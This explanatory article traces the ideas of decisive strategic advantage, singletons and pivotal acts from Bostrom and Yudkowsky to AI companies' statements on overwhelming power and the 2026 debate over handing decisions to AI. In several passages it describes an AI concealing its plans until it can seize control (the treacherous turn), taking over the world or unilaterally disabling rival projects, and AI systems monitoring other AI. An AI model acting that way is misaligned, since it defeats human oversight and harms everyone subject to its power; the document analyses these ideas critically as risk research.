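# Decisive strategic advantage and pivotal acts: how AI developers and researchers talk about one actor gaining overwhelming power

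## What the two terms mean and where they came from

"Decisive strategic advantage" and "pivotal act" are terms from the literature on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it is so much stronger than everyone else that it could take over the world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A pivotal act is a single action, normally taken with the help of a very capable AI, that makes humanity's long-run prospects much better. Most people who use the phrase have in mind stopping every other project that might build a dangerous AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote up the idea about a year after Bostrom's book.

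Both men were writing about machines far more capable than any that existed then. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Whether such a machine would do what anybody wanted depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend and to do no unintended harm. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler writes that rocket scientists have precise engineering for reaching places nobody has been, while AI companies are still practising alchemy when they aim their systems at particular goals and values.

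An AI could hold a decisive strategic advantage whether or not anyone had aligned it, but using an AI to perform a pivotal act requires one that is aligned at least well enough for that task.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. He treats whether the holder would use it as a separate question. Some later writers dislike this separation. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, includes a plausible will to act in his own definition.

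The advantage is also relative to what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Grace (2014) led an online reading group on the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, and in its discussion, *Superintelligence 7*, participants debated a favourite historical case. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men, and one participant took the fact that it happened twice as proof that it wasn't a fluke. Others answered that the Spaniards had also brought diseases they were immune to, and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. The objection is fair as history but weaker against the concept, because Bostrom's wording covers "other" advantages besides technological ones, and an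 AI looking for allies might find some too.

Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" requires enough power to dominate the world, which is more than the power to destroy. An AI that wiped out most of humanity and perished in the process would never have had it. The EA Forum entry suggests that domination may even require safety from attacks nobody has invented yet. This requirement looks too high for anyone worried about catastrophe, so Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposed the weaker "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society.

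Bostrom thought a large, well-funded project was the most likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but he was less sure of this for AI than for other routes to superintelligence. The last breakthrough in AI might come from a small group or one person, and he wrote that a lone hacker "cannot be excluded either" (quoted in a blog's 2020 chapter summary of *Superintelligence*). What a technology can do for its owner also depends on the owner's size. Grace remarked that the United States, already a large fraction of the world, might have dominated the rest with the early atomic bomb, but that a small group inside the country would have found this hard.

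The AI itself may also hold the decisive strategic advantage, and this case worried Bostrom most. He imagines an AI that finds a way to fulfill its instructions that its sponsor would hate. If the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom argues, any attempt to stop it will fail. If it does not, it may hide its plan until it is too strong for anyone to resist. In either case, he says, the result is a treacherous turn. The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" can therefore describe either a government that controls a powerful AI or an AI that no government controls, so readers have to check each time which one a writer means.

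How anyone could get so far ahead depends largely on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. A fast takeoff lasts days or weeks, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described what he called an intelligence explosion. As Pimpale recounts it, Good observed that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing still more intelligent machines, and that this cycle could repeat until humans were far behind. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s, and both Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed it further. Yudkowsky thought the process might take days or even hours.

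A project that went through an intelligence explosion before anyone else had started would have no serious rivals within a week. If several projects improve together over years, it is harder for one to gain a large lead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reports that people summarize Bostrom and Yudkowsky's original picture as one AI, built by one project, undergoing an intelligence explosion all by itself and gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But Bostrom thought the leading project would quite possibly gain that advantage even without a fast takeoff.

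### The singleton

In Bostrom's scheme, an actor could use a decisive strategic advantage to form a singleton, a term he had introduced years earlier. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002, and a journal published the paper in 2006. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

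A singleton could be a world dictator, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody was able to threaten. Bostrom also allows for one with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, or if a moral code spread that told its followers to favour one another and they could enforce it among themselves, the people and the code together would count as an agency in his sense. A singleton run by a machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life.

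All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, which is why Bostrom gave them one name. For example, a singleton could stop an arms race that independent powers may be unable to stop, even if all of them would rather avoid it. But he also warned of the danger of a bad singleton. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, other states overtake it, some of its people leave, and the rest can see that its neighbours are doing better. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures because it would have no neighbours. It might also last forever, if surveillance and other security technology let it head off every internal challenge. Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

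Bostrom's 2005 paper already uses phrases close to "decisive strategic advantage". It describes a state, an elite group or an individual with a "decisive technological advantage", and an agency that gains a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. Bostrom says the agency could use such a lead to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies that mattered to its security. He cites Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, a 1980s book about nanotechnology, for this point, so the worry about one actor pulling far ahead existed before people connected it to AI.

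In the paper, one outcome that a singleton could prevent is a person or group seizing a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everybody else or grab enormous resources. Bostrom reasons that a singleton people set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly than one that grew out of somebody's private lead. He was not recommending that the first group with a breakthrough take charge.

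### Pivotal act

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of machines smarter than people. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2015 he wrote an entry on the pivotal act for Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped build. *Pivotal act* now defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later.

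The absurd-looking time span is meant to exclude achievements such as curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Both would be splendid, but they would leave the alignment problem unchanged. Making a billion dollars on the stock market fails for the same reason. The entry does count as pivotal an enhancement of human intelligence so strong that the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. It also counts an AI of limited scope that prevents any hostile superintelligence from appearing, preferably for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage.

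The entry introduces "pivotal act" as a "guarded" term, one that readers should take care not to stretch. Yudkowsky expected the stretching to go a certain way. Somebody has a project, it turns out to matter less than he thought, and he then argues that it is still *relevant* by some longer route. One of the worked examples is an AI sealed in a box that can do a single thing: check whether a theorem chosen in advance has a proof from the standard axioms of set theory. Its operators throw the proof away and keep only the verdict. This is about as safe as a powerful AI could be, and nobody knows how to save the world with it. Its defender may say that it would advance mathematics, and that alignment research needs mathematics. But mathematics has many other inputs, and one more would hardly change anyone's chances. (If somebody did think up a brilliant use for the device, the entry adds, MIRI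 would move it up its list of priorities.)

In another example, a funder worried about extinction offers money for "AI safety", and an applicant proposes a paper on robotic trucks and unemployment because he knows he can finish it. When asked for the connection, he explains that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and hostile countries are worse at avoiding an AI arms race. Each link may well be true, but Yudkowsky objects that almost anything qualifies by this standard, so the money goes to papers that academics would have written anyway.

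The entry also illustrates the term with a card game. Someone deals from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones fatal, until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. Every lesser AI is an ordinary card, and it makes no difference how many of those come first. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 per cent to 90 would be pivotal even though the game continued. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. The entry sets no threshold between one percentage point and eighty, so cases in that range are a matter of judgement. I think the definition is weaker in excluding one-point improvements, because many of them together might add up to a great deal.

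From the start, Yudkowsky used the concept to work out what the least dangerous useful AI would look like. The question in the entry is whether there is some pivotal act such that an AI that did only that would be a good deal safer to build. Perfect safety is easy to get if usefulness doesn't matter, and his example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. But most acts big enough to qualify seem to need general intelligence, which is what makes an AI dangerous.

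The entry originally applied "pivotal" to any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, good or bad. Its list included both an AI taking over the universe for its own purposes and the enhancement of human intelligence. This caused trouble in conversation, because the difficulty of the easiest pivotal act depends on whether destroying the world counts, and destroying it looks far easier than saving it. Yudkowsky had suggested "pivotal achievement" for the good cases, but few people adopted the term.

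The issue became pressing in November 2021, when MIRI was publishing a series of long conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers, and many readers met the term for the first time. On 16 November another contributor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, changed the entry to match how people already used the term. Since then, a pivotal act has been good by definition. The revised entry used "existential catastrophes" for the bad events and "astronomically significant events" for both kinds together, though the latter phrase has not caught on.

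The new readers immediately questioned what the definition covered. One question was whether dropping a nuclear weapon on every semiconductor factory on Earth would count. Yudkowsky said no, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation and be back in the same position. One reader objected that if AI were going to kill everybody within six months to two years, ten more years would give people five to twenty times as long to solve alignment, and that this was surely pivotal. The disagreement is about what happens in the extra time. A delay meets the definition if there is some way to use the time to reach a lasting solution, or if the delay can continue for as long as the solution takes. The second condition explains the stock example of the period, an AI that destroys the world's AI chips and keeps anyone from making more.

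### A position and a deed

An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage and do nothing with it. The standard example is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates from the Trinity test of 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based closely on Bostrom's chapter, says the United States could have built up its arsenal and then threatened or carried out a first strike on the Soviet Union, or used its monopoly to bargain for a world authority. Bertrand Russell at times supported preventive war, and so did the mathematician John von Neumann. The Baruch plan of 1946 went some way toward the second option. It would have put atomic weapons under the control of a United Nations agency and barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing penalties for breaking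 the rules. Stalin saw that the Western side could outvote him, and the plan collapsed, but the United States still did not strike before its monopoly ended.

It is doubtful whether the Americans had the advantage they failed to use. A participant in Grace's reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost a huge part of its territory, army and industry to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. Losing a few more cities, if the bombers got through, might only have sent the Red Army across the rest of Europe. This seems right for the first year, when only a handful of bombs existed. The case for an American advantage is stronger for the end of the nuclear monopoly than for its beginning. The example still illustrates Bostrom's distinction between having such an advantage and using it.

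Bostrom gave reasons to think that an AI would be less restrained than people. A state will hardly ever stake all its territory on a chance of gaining a tenth more, but an AI may not mind such a gamble. People who plot to seize power must worry that a smaller faction among them will seize it from the rest, while a single AI with a consistent goal has no factions. A first strike on Soviet cities would have caused terrible loss of life and been a grave moral wrong, but an AI might find a way to disarm everyone without bloodshed. Bostrom did not claim that an AI was bound to act, because more power might do little to serve its goals, or it might be unsure what to do.

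An actor can also perform a pivotal act without dominating anyone. In Arbital's most detailed example, an AI can build a device that scans human brains and runs them on computers. Its operators copy fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them a century to work on alignment in less than four days. The researchers might fail, so the act does not save the world by itself, but it greatly improves the odds because they would otherwise be working at ordinary speed while racing everyone else. The operators do this without stopping any rival project or giving orders to any government.

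The brain-scanning example relies on advanced nanotechnology, so it is reasonable to suspect that anyone with an AI able to do it probably has a decisive strategic advantage too, whether or not they use it. That suspicion is weaker for the enhancement of human intelligence, which a medical programme might achieve without an AI and without any power over other countries.

Domination does not guarantee a pivotal act. The entry's borderline cases include a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies, even though such a government would nearly be a singleton. An AI that used its advantage to exterminate humanity would do the opposite of a pivotal act.

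In everyday use, the two terms are closer in meaning than these definitions imply. Pimpale describes the pivotal act as using an aligned AI to take unilateral action that halts all competing AI projects and so locks in a good future. Some of those projects would belong to powerful states or be protected by them. To halt them all without consent, an actor would need to be able to overcome those states or act before they could respond, which is most of what Bostrom's definition requires.

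## What AI companies say about one actor gaining overwhelming power

AI companies write a lot about one actor pulling far ahead in AI, but they seldom use the terms "decisive strategic advantage" and "pivotal act", which are still used mostly by safety researchers and forecasters. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses neither term in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry between the United States and China. It uses the phrases "commanding lead", "overwhelming AI advantage" and "AI dominance" instead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used "predominance" and "runaway advantage".

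"Lead" is a vaguer term than "decisive strategic advantage" because it can mean being three months or three years ahead. When a company says it wants its country to lead, readers still have to work out how big a lead it means and what the country would do with it.

Pivotal acts are even harder to find in company statements. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes planning for them, wrote in 2022 that successful AI labs did not seem to espouse them. His observation is weak evidence about private intentions, because a company planning to shut down its rivals would have good reason to keep quiet. But it fits OpenAI's and Anthropic's main published statements on the subject, in which they ask for export controls, oversight and international agreements, and do not propose that one company stop everyone else.

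### OpenAI's founders and the Charter

OpenAI's founders worried early on that one of them might gain overwhelming power. In September 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit, and its founders were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, wrote to Elon Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He said the structure under discussion gave Musk a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create. He argued that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how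 it connected to his political goals. The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

The founders had in mind one person controlling a company and, through its AI, everybody else. They assumed AGI would bring that much power, which puts them close to Bostrom. They were also negotiating shares and titles at the time, so each had a motive to see the others as potential tyrants. But they weren't writing for the public, so the emails are better evidence of what they believed than most company statements are. The emails leave open what a properly designed company would do with such power.

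In its April 2018 Charter, a short list of principles, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

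If OpenAI kept its promise to help the leading project, the race would have one fewer competitor, which would reduce the pressure to skimp on safety. The help would also make the leading project stronger, and that project might end up with the kind of power that worried Sutskever, though OpenAI would have approved of it. OpenAI did not say who would judge the other project's values, what that project would owe the rest of the world, or how much concentration of power counts as undue.

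The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes a later post in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, call for an international body that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. They also back away from OpenAI's goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and write of people and machines working together. Such a body would do by agreement some of what a pivotal act is supposed to do unilaterally. It would have authority over every leading developer, including OpenAI, if the governments concerned, above all those of the United States and China, agreed to grant it.

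### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay mostly about the good that powerful AI could do, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and keep its adversaries from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer than fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped that democracies could then make their advantage last.

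Amodei called this an "entente" strategy. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, reports that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and he argues that it goes against America's security interests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American lead at greater length a few months before Amodei's essay.

In Amodei's plan, democracies hold power over autocracies, especially China. He does not explain how the democracies would settle disputes among themselves, or what they would do if a large nuclear-armed country rejected the bargain.

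Amodei returned to the subject at length in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he imagines powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one country's military owned such a system and no other country had an equivalent, he writes, the others would lose at every turn, as mice would in a war with humans. He describes four ways the system could bring this about. Millions or billions of armed drones might form an unbeatable army. AI surveillance might break into any computer system and produce a list of everyone who disagrees with the government. An AI that had known a person for years might talk them into almost any ideology. The system might also act as a "virtual Bismarck" and plan the whole campaign.

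Amodei is describing a decisive strategic advantage, though he doesn't use the term. His mechanism is close to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, and he fears that it would let the leader keep extending its lead until nobody could catch up. He thinks nuclear weapons might protect the countries that fell behind, but he is "not totally sure" they would. He is also not content with a simple balance of power, because several autocracies with equally good AI could each crush their own people.

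Amodei concludes that authoritarian countries must not get powerful AI first. He argues that if the United States and its democratic allies achieved predominance in it, they could defend themselves against autocracies, contain them, and limit their abuses. He supports helping democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises a stronger position, that autocracy is no longer a form of government people can accept once powerful AI exists. He does not say how existing autocracies would end.

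The comparison with mice applies no matter who owns the datacenter, so if it is a good reason to fear a Chinese lead, people outside the coalition also have some reason to fear the coalition's. Amodei recognizes part of this problem. He would forbid democracies from using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without needing anyone else to obey. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses, under which some offensive uses of autonomous weapons might count as crimes against humanity. Such a taboo could protect foreigners too, but it would have to restrain the world's strongest military power, and he does not explain who would enforce it.

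### AI companies as possible usurpers

In the same essay, Amodei ranks the actors he worries about from most to least severe: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) picked out the passage on companies when the essay appeared on 26 January. Amodei, who is himself the chief executive of an AI company, writes that these companies run the datacenters, train the models and know best how to use them, and that some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people whom they might brainwash. He says they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to take over would be illegal or at least look very suspicious.

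He proposes milder remedies for companies than for China. He says that AI companies need careful scrutiny and limits on their ties to government, and that ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate. He also sees possible value in companies publicly committing not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda, though he offers this as a suggestion to the industry and not as a pledge by Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that a month later he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in a few companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

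In September 2026, a CBS interviewer asked Dario Amodei whether he would give the technology up to the government. Amodei said he would, to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. When pressed on whether he meant handing over Anthropic, he spoke only of "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, which would take years to work out. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a critical article in Obsolete, quotes the exchange.

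The critic objects that a democratic process for a technology this important would start with the question of whether to build it at all, and that Amodei has already decided this for everybody else. Joint governance would not answer this objection if it began after the systems existed. It would partly address Sutskever's old worry about a single person in control. But until such an arrangement exists, the companies keep whatever power they have.

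### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic turned Amodei's general idea into a policy programme on 14 May 2026. Its paper sets out two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for it by adopting AI faster in its economy and army. Anthropic estimates that the American lead was at least several months when the paper was written, and says such estimates are uncertain.

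Computing power largely explains the difference between the scenarios. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese labs keep up by smuggling chips, renting foreign datacenters, and carrying out "distillation attacks", in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts on American models and train their own systems on the answers. The company wants the American government to stop these practices and promote exports of American AI.

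Anthropic argues that a lead of a year or two matters because AI now helps to build AI, so an advantage in computing power produces better algorithms and then a lasting lead. It also argues that a government can deploy some new capabilities within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. In the favourable scenario, China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match what American labs release in 2028.

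Anthropic rejects the idea of a final victory, saying that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and that the competition will continue. This seems hard to reconcile with its own scenario, in which the lead strengthens America's coalition and the stronger coalition extends the lead. A lead that kept growing this way would become increasingly hard to distinguish from a decisive strategic advantage.

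The uses Anthropic gives for the lead are modest compared with those Bostrom describes. Anthropic argues that America's advantage would deter aggression, let democracies write the rules for AI, and give the United States leverage over China in trade and AI governance. It would also help with safety, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. As evidence that Chinese labs take less care, Anthropic notes that only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of the year before. It does not say what the United States should do if the leverage fails. The paper also omits Amodei's worry about democratic governments turning AI on their own citizens, which was prominent in January, even though every leading lab in the favourable scenario is in one country.

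ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the confident tone of Anthropic's paper and likens the company's policy writing to religious dogma, held without question or interest in contrary evidence. That criticism is too harsh for the chip figures, which Anthropic takes from outside analyses. It is fairer for the claim that a large lead would make China more willing to cooperate on safety, which the paper mostly asserts without support. A government that expects its rival's advantage to keep growing might be just as likely to try to disrupt it.

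### Handing power to the AI itself

So far, a person, company or government has held the power and used AI as a tool. In late 2026, the companies argued publicly about AI systems holding the power themselves. Critics use the term "handoverism" for the view that humans should, or inevitably will, hand governing decisions to AI.

Rival executives had been alluding to the subject for weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that earlier in November Altman said that if curing cancer meant losing all agency, control and voice in the future, it was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted on X that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. He was considering what the arrival of superintelligence would mean, just after Anthropic had made a breakthrough on a famous mathematics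 problem. Neither man named Anthropic as his target.

Three days later, Mills (2026) wrote in the Axios story *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic held the view that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among "some employees" that people will hand over authority, and in many cases should. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often called for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also mentioned an old product vision slide, made public in litigation, that described Anthropic's idea of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

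A consensus among some employees could mean most of the company or only a few people. The story also conflates expecting a handover with wanting one. Dean Ball, who leads the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, a competitor, calls the view a "silent consensus", but he told Mills that it is common in AI safety circles generally and that only some of the people who hold it think it good. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) says that posts on his team's blog give their authors' opinions, not OpenAI's positions.

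Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints. He wrote that humans should not surrender their free will to AI and called it absurd to suggest he thought otherwise. He said that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but argued that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He added that this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

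He also appealed to his record. In "Machines of Loving Grace" he had described AI as an aid that helps citizens find common ground, which clearly implied that people would still make the political decisions. In "The Adolescence of Technology" he had opposed AI companies usurping power, and he said this must include a company that usurped power and then gave it to an AI. He added that if he favoured a handover, he would say so, as he had with plenty of other unpopular opinions.

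In the rest of his post, Amodei distinguishes governing the world from automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a piece of software from start to finish. He accused Axios of blurring the two. He thinks automating tasks will save many lives but may also destroy jobs so quickly that society should slow or stop some uses. He is wary of relying on AI for alignment research, because people may not be able to trust the results. He does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one new model after another without meaningful human supervision, and he may want limits on that. He wrote that no single decision-maker should settle all these cases, and that some belong to governments, some to companies and some to individual consumers.

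Amodei ended by attacking his rivals. He argued that other companies sell much the same products and that their leaders repeat slogans about human control without doing anything differently. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) led with his phrase for this, "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei.

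His denial is clear about government, and his published essays mostly support it. Some of his earlier remarks are harder to place. *The Straits Times* points out that he did not address them, though he did defend his remark that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons, noting that Anthropic had risked its future to keep its current models out of such weapons. In February 2026 he told *The New York Times* that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That fits his category of tasks well enough, since a life-critical system such as a self-driving car doesn't govern anyone. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give humans orders, which gives them authority over people at work, if not over a country.

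The most awkward passage is in "Machines of Loving Grace", where, as Mills notes, Amodei describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Amodei offered this as one possibility and said that the AI's judgements could derive from human values, so the passage doesn't show that he recommends it. It does show that his distinction between governing and doing tasks leaves many cases in between. Castro (2026) similarly writes in the *Newsweek* article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry is finding the two increasingly difficult to keep apart.

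Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, looked for evidence against Amodei's denial and found little. He thinks it matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest counterexample he found was a slide from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. The speaker was not Amodei, and Mowshowitz doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval, but he thinks it shows how somebody at the company was thinking then. Mills's slide is also years old, but she describes it as a product vision slide, and it is not clear whether the two are the same. One or two slides from that period are weak evidence of what Anthropic wants in 2026. The passage about the AI-run economy is better evidence, because Amodei published it under his own name.

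Researchers at both companies also rejected the idea. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, denied and disavowed the silent consensus. His denial is some evidence against a claim about views inside the company, though he can't speak for every employee.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, believes humans should keep control and described a plan in which they use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems. The aligned systems would stay ahead of the misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks the present course will not achieve this and that people would quickly lose control. His plan also requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and he knows of no good way to set or enforce one.

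His plan keeps power away from the machines only by giving an advantage to whoever runs the aligned ones. If a single company or country runs them and can restrain every dangerous AI in the world, that starts to look like a decisive strategic advantage. If many governments and companies share the monitoring, none of them needs to be that far ahead, but they would all have to agree on which systems to restrain.

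Mowshowitz is harsher. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know a handover is unwelcome but have no better plan, so they say vaguely democratic things and hope a solution will turn up. He believes every alternative he has seen for a world with superintelligent AI is either worse or would soon collapse, so he thinks the only acceptable way to avoid a handover is not to build superintelligence.

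He also quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts under the name roon and notes that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle. Roon argues that the organisations that succeed have been those that give more of themselves over to AI, so all organisations drift that way whatever they intend. Anthropic's own figures fit this picture. According to The Straits Times, the company said in the filing for its stock market debut that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each version directly speeds up work on the next. This does not make Claude a government, but a company could hand over a great many decisions this way, one task at a time, while its chief executive sincerely opposed rule by AI.

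## The case for seeking a decisive lead

The argument for seeking a decisive lead starts with the prediction that a modest lead in AI could grow within months into power over everybody else. Bostrom, who set out the reasoning in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, was trying to predict what would happen and did not advise anyone to seek such power. Ten years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar prediction and argued that the United States and its allies should gain that power first.

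### The gap and the takeoff

Bostrom compares the gap between the leading project and the next one with the length of the takeoff. A takeoff shorter than the gap favours one winner, and a much longer takeoff favours several. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier session of Grace's reading group, puts the length of a moderate takeoff at months or years.

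Bostrom estimated the likely gap between two projects from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build. The slower country was about 49 months behind on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles with several separately aimed warheads. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so he thinks it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time.

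Six cases are a small sample, and all of them involved heavy engineering. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison to AI, because nobody has to build a factory to use them. He found a gap of several years there too. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of modern encryption in the early 1970s, and academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978.

Spying and globalisation may shrink the gaps further, but Bostrom expects some gap to remain, because a project that has chosen the worse approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. A participant in Grace's reading group didn't see why switching would take so long, since anyone with the leader's code could run it. Another answered that the rival might take a while to admit that its own approach was worse, and that the code might suit different computers. These reasons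 support a delay of weeks better than one of many months.

Imitation normally helps followers, whom Bostrom compares to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. But just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter, a project that falls far enough behind may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them. An AI system would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

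Bostrom then shows how a moderate takeoff could still produce one winner. Suppose it takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI begins to contribute more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world do, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. The last three months are very fast. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower, which started in month 6, doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Although their takeoffs overlap, the follower is still in the slow phase for three months after the leader reaches superintelligence.

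### The arithmetic of a lead

If capability doubles every D months, a leader who is L months ahead on the same growth curve is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. Suppose the lead is four months. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable. If it doubles every half-month, the lead spans eight doublings, and the leader is 256 times as capable.

Bostrom's own model is more extreme because the doubling time keeps shrinking. He defines the speed of improvement as the effort going into the system divided by how hard the system is to improve. If the AI does all the work and the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential, as in the formula. In his illustration, the difficulty instead falls as the AI gets better, and outside effort alone has been doubling capability every 18 months. Once the AI's own effort matches the outside effort, capability doubles in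 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. By then, a follower six months behind on the same curve would have increased its capability less than fourfold. Bostrom says that physical limits would eventually stop such growth.

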